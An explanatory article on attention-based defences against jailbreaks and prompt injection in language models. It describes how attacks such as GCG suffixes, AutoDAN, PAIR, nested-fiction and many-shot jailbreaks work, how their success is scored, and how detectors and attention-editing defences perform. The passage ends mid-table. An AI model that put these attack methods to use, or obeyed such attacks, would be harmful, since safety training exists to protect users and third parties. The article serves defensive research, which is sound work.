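# Attention-based defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

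## What is attention, and which attacks are these defences meant to stop?

Attention-based defences are methods for protecting large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, against text that attackers write to make them misbehave. Attention is the part of the model that sets how strongly each earlier piece of the input affects the processing of the current one. Some defences measure these strengths to look for signs of an attack. Others change them so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests or ignores instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email.

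### How attention works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn updates every vector. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token, appends its prediction to the text and repeats the process.

Most of the computation inside a layer of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, treats each token separately. Attention is the only mechanism that mixes information between tokens, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). For a model to refuse because of a harmful request halfway through the prompt, some information about that request has to reach the end of the prompt through attention. This makes attention a natural place to look for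 attacks and to intervene.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute attention separately and in parallel. The original translation model had eight heads per layer in stacks of six layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. For every token, a head multiplies the token's vector by three matrices learned in training, which produces three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. Loosely, the query encodes what information would be useful at the current position, the key encodes what information a token contains, and the value is the content that token contributes.

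To process the current token, the head compares that token's query *q* with the keys *K* of all tokens so far, and then mixes their values *V*:

attention weights = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*)

output = attention weights × *V*

Here *d* is the number of components in the query and in each key. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives one score per token, and divides every score by √*d*. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives one attention weight per token, between 0 and 1. The model also stops tokens from attending to later ones by setting the later tokens' scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

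Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with *d*, the number of components in each vector. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradients used in training are almost zero.

Suppose a head gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0, after the division. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is 0.67 times the first token's value vector, plus 0.24 times the second's, plus 0.09 times the third's.

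Because the weights always sum to 1, one can rise only if others fall. If the third token's score rises from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so the first token loses more than a third of its weight even though its own score is unchanged. Adding text has the same effect. A fourth token with a score of 2, added to the original three, cuts the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.40. In principle, anyone who can add text to a prompt can therefore reduce the attention on a harmful request without changing the request itself.

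### Attention sinks

A head's weights have to sum to 1 even when no earlier token matters to what the head does. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term, averaged attention over 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens and found that the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in every layer except the bottom two. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the opening marker.

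Most of this attention seems to do very little, because a large weight on a small value vector adds almost nothing to the output. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key and value vectors are both much smaller than those of other tokens, but its key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker and changes almost nothing. They argue that attending to the marker is useful because it stops a deep model from blending its tokens into one another. When they removed the marker, the effect of swapping a single word in a prompt spread further through Gemma's token vectors.

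It is still unclear whether attention sinks have so little effect. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis according to which the sink encodes structured, global information that shapes the model's output.

For a defence, the sink is mostly a complication. If a head places 80% of its attention on the first token, the rest of the input shares the remaining 20%, and a harmful request whose share drops from 6% to 3% has lost half its attention, although the raw figure has changed by only three percentage points. A method that changes attention also has to avoid disturbing the sink by accident. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which groups the opening marker with the chat template's other formatting tokens, separately from text supplied by the user or anyone else. One of the paper's two test models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, has an explicit sink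 in its architecture, and the method needed a separate setting for it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. A third party plants an instruction in data the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool, and the model obeys it. Shilov and colleagues describe this failure as a model mistaking an attacker's planted text for authorised commands. They consider the problem largely unsolved, even though the leading models have become substantially harder to attack.

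A jailbreak prompt contains a request that the model should refuse from anyone, so a defence can try to keep the model's attention on that request. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Forwarding a file, for example, is fine when the user asks for it but not when the instruction comes from a stranger's email, so training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection. However, the software around the model can usually track where each piece of text came from and label it as trusted or untrusted. Such labels can't separate a jailbreak's harmful request from the text wrapped around it, because both arrive together from the same person.

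### The attacks that the studies use

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) describes a jailbreak prompt as a harmful request with other text before it, after it or on both sides. The attacks differ in how they produce the surrounding text and how much access to the model they need.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, adds a suffix after the request and improves it token by token. It uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access. The suffixes tend to look like gibberish. AutoDAN produces more readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the candidates that make the attacker's desired answer most probable. It needs those probabilities from the target model but not the gradients. PAIR works with black-box access. A second language model rewrites the prompt after each reply from the target, and another model rates the progress.

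DeepInception hides the request inside layers of fiction, and ReNeLLM rewords it and nests it in a harmless-looking task. Many-example attacks, usually called many-shot jailbreaking, put a long run of invented dialogues before the request. In each one an assistant complies with a harmful question, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Hu and colleagues used a mild version, with only eight examples per prompt because of memory limits.

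In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran most of these attacks on the same undefended model, Llama 2-7B, with harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520. They scored each attack twice, once by matching the replies against fixed rules and once by asking GPT-4o to judge them.

| Attack | Access to the target model | Average queries | Success by rule matching | Success by GPT-4o judge |
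|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 499 | 37% | 17% |
| AutoDAN | Output probabilities | 48 | 29% | 26% |
| PAIR | Replies only | 12 | 28% | 12% |
| DeepInception | Replies only | 6 | 69% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM | Replies only | 4 | 71% | 64% |

The nested scenarios beat GCG on both measures with a tiny fraction of the queries, even though GCG has more access to the model. The exact figures deserve some caution, though, because the paper reports three different judged success rates for ReNeLLM on this model. The rate is 43% in the preliminary comparison, 64% in the main comparison of attacks and 84% in the undefended baseline of the comparison of defences. The preliminary comparison used the full AdvBench and the main one used a subset, which might explain the first gap. The paper gives no reason for the second.

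Prompt injection attackers can use the same techniques. Shilov and colleagues tested their defence with optimised suffixes and with a language model they had trained to write injections. They aimed both attacks at the defence itself, which is a much harder test than a fixed set of prompts.

### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, but what counts as an attempt varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that published rates normally give the share of goals an attack achieved, and a single goal may involve hundreds of tries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three rates: the average over all tries, the share of goals for which at least one of *N* tries works, and the share for which at least one of several versions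 of the attack works.

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can still be very likely to succeed at least once in many tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 tries, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison on Llama 2 13B in which a new attack had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG. They found that the new attack had drawn 392 replies per request, while GCG had drawn one. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a highly random sampling setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

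Researchers then need a way to decide whether a reply counts as a successful attack. Keyword matching takes the least computation. It counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 such phrases and also rejects replies shorter than ten characters. Keyword matching can mistake an unusually worded refusal for a success, or count a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies. Researchers may instead use a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise harmful replies) or ask a general language model to grade the reply against written criteria.

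Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three models by keyword matching, by a classifier, and by a model judge that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The mean success rates were 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8% respectively. For PAIR on Llama 2-7B they were 88%, 60% and 8%. (Pu and colleagues reported 28% for PAIR on the same model by rule matching, so such figures are hard to compare between studies.) The gap was widest for attacks that translate the request into a less common language, which scored 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by the model judge. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

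Keyword matching measures whether the model refused, while a model judge comes closer to measuring whether the attacker got anything useful. These measures often disagree, because a model that no longer refuses may also have become less competent. Souly, Lu and colleagues observed this loss of competence in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), and concluded that earlier scoring methods had significantly overstated how well jailbreaks work. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that replies that neither refuse nor clearly help are the hardest to classify.

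Even better judges give different success rates for the same replies. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic evaluators the same 520 replies of Llama-3-8B to GCG prompts. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% from a human annotator. The lowest rate came from the HarmBench classifier, which Hu and colleagues use to score their defence. It missed most of the successes the annotator had marked, nearly all of them replies to requests for misinformation. The highest came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Only one person labelled the replies, so the human figure is more a reference point than ground truth.

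Judge errors matter most when a defence works well. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured attack success rate equals the true rate times the judge's hit rate, plus the share of attacks that fail times the judge's false alarm rate. Suppose the true success rate against a defended model is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures. The measured rate is then about 4.7%, and most of that comes from false alarms. A gap of a point or two between two strong defences therefore means little, particularly if one of them changes the style of the model's replies and with it the judge's error rate.

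Prompt injection may be easier to score than jailbreaks, because the attacker often wants a specific action, such as a call to a software tool, and a program can check whether the model took it.

### Measuring attention and changing it

A defence that measures attention lets the model process the prompt as usual, condenses the attention weights into one or a few numbers, and compares these with a threshold. Pu and colleagues build their score from attention entropy, which is high when attention spreads widely over the input. *Attention Tracker* (2024) instead looks for attention that moves from the user's task to injected text. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that a single pass through the model is enough to measure this shift. Both methods only classify the input, and the operator still has to decide what to do with the result. Researchers judge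 such detectors by the share of attacks they catch and the share of harmless inputs they wrongly flag.

Defences that change attention alter the formula itself. Hu and colleagues divide the scores by a number below 1 before the softmax, which widens the gaps between the scores and concentrates the weights on fewer tokens. Shilov and colleagues scale down the attention that flows to untrusted text, by a different learned amount in each head. These changes don't require detecting an attack, but they can also affect harmless prompts, so researchers have to show that the model keeps its utility, meaning its performance on ordinary tasks.

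Some defences combine the two. When the score used by Pu and colleagues passes its threshold, their system puts a warning before the prompt to try to draw the model's attention back to the harmful part. Attention calibration is a convenient name for any step with that aim, whether it adds text or changes the weights directly.

Defenders need access to a model's internals to read or change its attention weights. Reading them requires a copy of the model or the cooperation of whoever runs it, and changing them requires control over the computation. *Attention Tracker* lists this as a limitation, since only the developer of a closed model normally has such access. Developers can use these defences on their own systems, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of an attention tracker on the same Gemini model that the attacks had targeted.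 A company that uses a closed model over the internet cannot do the same unless the developer offers it as a service. Open-weight models give defenders the access they need, but also give attackers the same weights and gradients.

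## Does attention shift when an attack succeeds, and does the shift cause the success?

Defences that try to restore a model's attention to the harmful request assume that a jailbreak works by drawing attention away from it. There is good evidence that attention to the request falls during some attacks. It is much harder to tell whether this fall causes the model to comply, since a jailbreak prompt changes many things inside the model at once.

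### Attention on sensitive words

Pu and colleagues looked at how much attention Llama 2 pays to the sensitive words in a jailbreak prompt. They reason that certain verbs and nouns, such as the name of a weapon and the verb for making it, tend to set off a model's safety training. Their measure is

sensitive-word attention = (1/*Z*) × (sum of the attention weights on sensitive words)

The sum covers every head in every layer at every step of generating the answer. *Z* corrects for the number of steps, layers, heads and tokens, so the result is a kind of average attention weight.

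They computed this measure for five attacks on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, using requests from AdvBench. TAP is related to PAIR and explores several lines of rewriting at once, and BaitAttack is an earlier attack by Pu and others. Each cell below gives the 7B figure, then the 13B figure.

| Attack | Sensitive-word attention | Success by rule matching | Success by GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
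| PAIR | 0.0096 / 0.0092 | 28% / 31% | 12% / 15% |
| TAP | 0.0089 / 0.0091 | 30% / 35% | 23% / 29% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 / 0.0085 | 69% / 63% | 28% / 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 / 0.0072 | 71% / 69% | 43% / 67% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 / 0.0048 | 72% / 88% | 65% / 86% |

Averaged over the two models, attention falls from 0.0094 for PAIR to 0.0053 for BaitAttack, while success by rule matching rises from 29% to 80%. (The BaitAttack average should be about 0.0051, going by the two figures behind it.)

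On these averages, attacks with less attention on sensitive words always have higher success rates. If the two were unrelated, five attacks would line up this way only once in 120 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But five averages aren't enough to tell which difference between the attacks affects success, because the attacks also differ in how they reword the request, what kind of story they put around it and how many attempts they make.

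The size of the shift also predicts success poorly. On the 7B model, DeepInception draws about 9% less attention to sensitive words than PAIR but succeeds more than twice as often, as measured by rule matching. BaitAttack draws 24% less than ReNeLLM and succeeds about equally often by that measure, although its success rate is much higher than ReNeLLM's when GPT-4o is the judge.

Prompt length alone could produce much of this pattern. A head that spread its attention evenly would give each token a weight of about 0.0094 over 106 tokens and about 0.0053 over 189. Real attention is far from even, but a longer prompt always divides the same total among more tokens, and Pu and colleagues did not compare prompts of equal length. The paper also defines sensitive words simply as verbs and nouns, so it is unclear how the measure treats ordinary verbs and nouns in the harmless text around the request.

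Comparing successful and failed prompts of the same length from the same attack would be more informative. The paper shows one failed and one successful prompt. In the failed prompt, attention stays on the words that express the harm, while in the successful one it moves to a harmless programming task. This single pair illustrates the idea but provides little evidence for it.

### Attention slipping

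Hu and colleagues deal with the length problem better. They follow the same harmful request through an attack and compute an attention rate for each head:

attention rate = (attention on the harmful request during the attack) / (attention on the same request without the attack)

Both quantities are sums of the head's attention weights over the tokens of the request, measured just before the model writes the first token of its answer. A rate of 0.5 means the request has lost half its attention in that head. The ratio compares each head with itself, so a head that places most of its attention on a sink can still show a clear change.

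The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and ran GCG for 2,000 steps on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The attention rate fell in all four models, a pattern the researchers call attention slipping. In Gemma 2, the median over all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end.

Added length may explain why the rate started below 1, but it can't explain the further fall from 0.8 to 0.3, because the suffix had 60 tokens throughout. The optimised suffix therefore takes attention away from the request.

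The fall in attention on the request might still be a by-product of the attack rather than a cause of its success. GCG keeps changes to the suffix that make the attacker's desired answer more likely. To affect the answer, the suffix has to influence the last position in the prompt, and attracting attention is an obvious way to do that. Because a head's weights sum to 1, the request then loses weight whether or not that loss helps the attack succeed. A useful control would be to optimise a suffix of the same length for a harmless effect, such as making the answer begin with a particular greeting, and see whether attention on the request falls as far. Hu and colleagues do not report such a control.

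The paper's own results also suggest that attention slipping isn't enough for a jailbreak. Without a defence, GCG succeeded against Qwen2.5 63% of the time but against Llama 3.1 only 11% of the time, and the paper describes Gemma 2 as similarly resistant. Yet attention slipped in all four models, and it fell sharply in Gemma 2. The published distributions pool all heads and don't separate successful attempts from failed ones, so they don't show whether the successful prompts lost more attention.

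Other attacks don't have a clear path from failure to success that researchers can follow, so Hu and colleagues worked backwards from finished jailbreak prompts. They tested GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking on all four models. In each prompt, they replaced 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0% of the tokens around the harmful request, chosen at random, with the letter "x", and measured attention and success at each level. The more of the original text they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

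This masking extends the correlation to two more attacks and roughly preserves the prompt's length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attention. When "x" replaces half of a role-playing story, the model might refuse because it attends more to the request or because it no longer has a coherent scenario to follow.

The same problem affects another test with two existing defences. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the answers, and Token Highlighter shrinks the vectors of the tokens that contribute most to the jailbreak. As Hu and colleagues made each defence stronger, GCG succeeded less often and attention on the request recovered. Both defences change the attack text, so the recovery in attention could again be a side effect of damaging the attack.

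### Suffixes that dominate the end of the prompt

An attention head's output is an average of value vectors, weighted by attention. The text around a harmful request can therefore change that output both by taking attention away from the request and by adding its own content. The attention rate measures only the loss of attention to the request.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, started from the observation that some GCG suffixes are much more universal than others, meaning that they work on many more harmful requests that weren't used to create them. To trace how a suffix works, they cut the attention between chosen groups of tokens and also copied internal vectors from one run of the model into another.

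The attack depended on information flowing from the suffix to the last chat-template tokens. These formatting tokens follow the user's message and mark the start of the model's turn. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the last of these tokens, so their vectors largely determine whether the answer opens with a refusal.

The researchers measured the suffix's share of this flow with a dominance score, which uses dot products to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes to what attention adds to the template tokens. Attention weights alone could mislead because they leave out the size of the value vectors. GCG suffixes dominated this process to an unusual degree, which the paper calls hijacking, and the more universal suffixes did so more strongly.

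That link is another correlation, but the researchers also intervened on the mechanism. According to the summary of the version in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, strengthening it made GCG suffixes up to five times more universal in some cases, and suppressing it at least halved the attack's success with little loss of utility. Both results support the view that the mechanism helps cause the attack to succeed.

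According to *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database, the suppression takes the 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens with the highest attention weights and shrinks each to a tenth of its size. This requires no training, and the operator doesn't have to know which part of the user's text is the suffix.

The suppression acts after the softmax, so weight taken from the suffix does not pass to the harmful request. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.60 on the suffix and 0.05 on the request, and the two have equally large value vectors. Cutting the suffix's contribution to a tenth reduces it to 0.06, while the request's stays at 0.05. The attack can therefore fail without the request regaining any attention weight. But the request does gain relative influence, from a twelfth of the suffix's contribution to nearly the same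 amount. The experiment cannot show whether refusals return because the suffix is weaker or because the request counts for more by comparison.

Promptfoo also describes a detector based on the dominance score. The operator first selects the roughly 2% of heads whose scores differ most between harmless and adversarial prompts. At run time, the detector computes the score on those heads and blocks a prompt that scores too high. The entry gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. Since the study focuses on GCG, the detector may do much worse on a fictional scenario or a reworded request, which may not dominate the template tokens in the same way.

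*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying these sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so an 84% cut would take a success rate of 50% down to 8%. These tokens clearly don't fit the usual picture of a sink as a place where a head can put attention with little effect.

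The same paper traces the effect to the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal vector for harmful prompts and its average for harmless ones. The model tends to refuse when a prompt's vector has a large component in this direction, and removing that component stops the refusals. A suffix could therefore work by attracting attention and, through it, shifting the final tokens' vectors away from the refusal direction.

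In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied when a suffix made in one setting also works in another. Three properties correlated strongly with success: how much the prompt activates the refusal direction without the suffix, how strongly the suffix pushes away from that direction, and how large the suffix's effects are in other directions. Similarity in meaning between prompts predicted success only weakly. None of the three properties measures attention on the request.

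### Signs of harm that survive an attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that a model's internal signs of harm weaken during a jailbreak but don't disappear. If the jailbreak worked simply by hiding the request, those signs should disappear along with the model's refusal.

The researchers ran about 10,000 jailbreak prompts, made with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking and other methods, on two models. They paired each plain request with its jailbreak version and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the first but complied with the second. That left 176 pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

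They took the refusal direction from a middle layer (layer 12 of Llama 3 and layer 14 of Llama 2) and worked backwards to find the corresponding direction in the output of each earlier head. Each head's score is the dot product of this corresponding direction and the head's output at the end of the prompt. A high score means the head pushes the model towards refusing.

The researchers compared each head's scores on harmless prompts, refused requests and successful jailbreaks. They measured the overlap between two sets of scores as the shared area under their estimated distributions, which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. They kept the heads whose scores for refused requests and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5, and checked how the jailbreaks changed these heads' scores.

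Of the 416 heads examined in Llama 3, 80 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts and stayed fairly stable under attack. Another 21 became less active and 17 became more active. The paper calls the suppressed heads "adversarially compromised" and the strengthened heads "safety-aligned". More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. Llama 2 had 43 stable, 20 suppressed and 19 strengthened heads, distributed similarly across its layers.

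The counts depend heavily on the cutoff. In Llama 3, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads and a cutoff of 0.6 gives 45. Yin and colleagues say their main conclusions hold throughout this range, but the groups are better understood as two ends of a continuum than as distinct kinds of head.

The researchers then tested whether suppressing the heads is enough to stop a refusal. They gave the models harmful requests without any jailbreak text and subtracted a fixed multiple of the refusal direction from the outputs of chosen heads. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3 70B. The table shows how often the models complied.

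| Model | No heads changed | 8 suppressed heads changed | All suppressed heads changed | Same number of random heads changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 0% | 95.0% | 99.5% (21 heads) | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | about 0% | 81.6% | 83.7% (20 heads) | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | about 6% | about 7% | about 98% (62 heads) | not reported |

A few heads in the smaller models can thus determine whether the model refuses. The 70B model needed changes to about 40 heads before it complied 95% of the time. The results for this model are more tentative because the researchers had only 40 successful jailbreaks to identify the heads and 50 requests for the test.

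The comparison with random heads makes general damage an unlikely explanation, and Yin and colleagues report that the answers stayed coherent. A stricter comparison would draw the random heads from the same early layers, where a change can spread through more layers. The researchers also didn't run standard capability tests on the altered models. They claim only that suppression is sufficient for compliance, and leave open whether real attacks work in other ways.

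Real jailbreaks might also suppress these heads when they fail. The analysis contains only successful ones, so it can't rule this out.

To find what suppresses the heads, the researchers split each head's score into contributions from individual tokens. A token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by how far its value vector points towards refusal, relative to harmless prompts. The tokens of the harmful request contributed about equally to both groups of heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The groups differed in the contribution of the surrounding jailbreak text, which had a median of about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones, in standard deviations measured on harmless prompts.

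According to this analysis, the jailbreak text pushes some heads away from refusal, rather than only drawing their attention away from the request. The analysis doesn't rule out attention slipping, though. The request's contribution could be close to zero because its value vectors don't point towards refusal in these heads, or because the heads now give it very little weight. Comparing the same tokens' attention weights with and without the attack, as Hu and colleagues do, would help show which explanation is right.

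The surviving signs of harm are also weaker than the paper's title might suggest. One of the paper's measures, the average strength of activation along the refusal direction in the middle layers, fell by 44% in Llama 2, from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 on successful jailbreaks. It fell by 28% in Llama 3 8B and by 11% in the 70B model. The measure ignores the sign of the activation, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes towards it. Suppressing the strengthened heads during an attack reduced the average by another 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3 8B, which suggests that these heads supply part of the remaining signal.

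Even a weakened signal can be useful for detection. Yin and colleagues built a detector that selects the heads whose scores best separate harmful from harmless prompts, averages the highest scores for a new prompt and compares the result with a threshold. It runs the model once and doesn't require training the model or a separate classifier, but the operator has to set the threshold using labelled examples. The detector uses the heads' outputs, which depend on the content the heads retrieve as well as on their attention weights.

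The researchers tested the detector on ten collections of prompts with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. They measured F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1 (higher is better), and averaged it over the two classes. On Llama 3 8B, the detector's weighted average was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a classifier trained specifically for this purpose. Counting the model's own refusals as detections gave 0.797.

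The narrow lead over WildGuard comes from collections of ordinary user messages. On all three collections of adversarial prompts, WildGuard did better:

| Collection of adversarial prompts | Detector on Llama 3 8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial part | 0.891 | 0.922 |
| SALAD-Bench | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.943 | 0.978 |

The detector's weighted average also varied by model. It was 0.860 on Qwen 7B but only 0.752 on Llama 2 7B, where the detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the three adversarial collections. On a set of harmless prompts that safety systems often mistake for harmful ones, the version for Llama 3 8B correctly passed 41.8%, compared with 32.9% for the model itself. All of these tests are static, so they show that the signal persists under existing attacks but not that it would persist against someone trying to remove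 it.

### Would more attention on the request bring back refusals?

The most direct test would amplify the harmful request's contribution to the heads' output, leave the surrounding text's contribution unchanged, and check whether the model refuses again. None of these studies ran that test, but their interventions limit what lost attention can explain. Yin and colleagues made models comply with plain harmful requests, where no jailbreak text was competing for attention, and Ben-Tov and colleagues made attacks fail without returning any attention weight to the request.

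These results fit better with the explanation that the text around the request pushes the model away from refusing. Attracting attention gives that text more influence over the end of the prompt and leaves less attention for the request. This loss of attention may well help the attack succeed, since less of the request's content remains to oppose the push, but it is probably not the whole cause.

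Attention calibration could still work under this explanation. Moving weight to the harmful request takes it away from other text, often the jailbreak, so the method might succeed mainly because it weakens the attack. Hu and colleagues allow for something similar in their own defence, Attention Sharpening. They expect it to help even when attention concentrates on the jailbreak text, because the model may then fail to identify what the attacker wants.

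The direct evidence that changing attention changes an attack's success comes from experiments on adversarial suffixes, mostly those made by GCG. For nested-scenario attacks such as ReNeLLM, the evidence is still only a correlation between attack success and attention to sensitive words. A defence that restores attention might also work against these attacks, but the suffix experiments give little reason to assume it would.

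## Can attention statistics flag a jailbreak before the model answers?

If a jailbreak changes how a model distributes its attention, that change might reveal the attack. Pu and colleagues built the Attention-Based Defense (ABD) on this idea. ABD computes a risk score based on how widely the model's attention spreads. If the score exceeds a threshold, ABD warns the model that the prompt may contain harmful instructions and asks it to look for them before answering. This warning is placed in front of the prompt.

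ABD adds text and doesn't edit any attention weights, though the paper describes this as calibrating the model's attention. If attention moves back to the harmful request, the added text causes the shift.

### How ABD scores a prompt

The main ingredient is attention entropy. For a single head at a single step of generating the answer, it is

attention entropy = −(sum of *a* × ln *a* over all tokens in the prompt)

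where *a* is the attention weight on each token. If all the attention is on one token, the entropy is 0. For three tokens with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 it is 0.83, and for weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 it is 1.02. The maximum for three tokens is ln 3, or about 1.10, when the weights are equal. ABD averages this quantity over all heads, layers and steps.

Prompt length affects attention entropy. A head that attends evenly to 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6, and one that attends evenly to 400 tokens has an entropy of 6.0, whatever the text is about. The 2024 preprint doesn't correct for this, so a long harmless prompt could score higher than a short jailbreak. The version published in 2025 divides by a factor that depends on the number of tokens, but it doesn't give the exact form. Dividing by the number of tokens would overcorrect, giving 0.046 for the shorter prompt and 0.015 for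 the longer one.

The two versions of the paper combine attention entropy with different second quantities:

2024 risk score = context dependency + σ × attention entropy

2025 risk score = attention entropy + β × conditional entropy

Context dependency is the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the part of the answer already written. There is no answer yet when the model chooses its first token, so the share is 1 for every prompt and only becomes informative later. Attention on the opening marker, which acts as an attention sink, also counts as attention on the prompt, so a head that mostly attends to the marker appears to depend heavily on context.

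Pu and colleagues compute the second term, conditional entropy, from attention weights, treating the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* as the probability of *j* given *i*. Conditional entropy is meant to measure how uncertain the model is about the next token, but an attention weight describes where a token draws information from, not which word is likely to follow. The term is therefore better understood as another measure of how widely attention spreads, this time between the tokens of the prompt.

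It is also unclear when ABD can compute the score. The preprint defines both of its quantities as averages over all the tokens the model generates, which would require a complete draft answer. Yet it also describes the system adding the warning before the prompt enters the model. An operator could run the model once for the score and again with the warning, or use only the first step of generation, but the paper doesn't specify either.

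The preprint suggests choosing the weight σ for each model so that the scores of plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts differ as much as possible, and then setting the threshold. ABD treats anything below the threshold as harmless. A plain harmful request, on which attention is supposed to stay concentrated, would pass without a warning, leaving the model's safety training to handle it.

### Comparison with Self-Reminder and SafeDecoding

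Pu and colleagues compare ABD with three other defences. One is a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It stops GCG's gibberish suffixes completely but has no effect on the other eight attacks in the test.

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, proposed the second, Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder to every prompt without trying to detect anything. According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the method puts a short instruction to be responsible and avoid harmful content before the user's message, and repeats the point in a sentence after it.

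SafeDecoding changes how the model picks the first few tokens of its answer. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that even when a jailbreak works, words that would begin a refusal are often still among the model's most probable next tokens. They fine-tune a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests, and then run the original and this more cautious "expert" side by side. Among the tokens that both models rank highly, the method replaces the original probability *p* with

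new probability = *p* + α × (expert's probability − *p*)

and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70 and "Sorry" 0.10, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.80. With α at 0.5, the values before rescaling are 0.40 for "Sure" and 0.45 for "Sorry", so a refusal becomes the more likely opening. After a few tokens the original model continues alone, which limits both the extra computation and the effect on harmless answers.

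The table shows attack success rates on Llama 2-7B, as judged by GPT-4o. PAP tries to persuade the model with techniques from social science. ABA is Pu and colleagues' own attack.

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | SafeDecoding | ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
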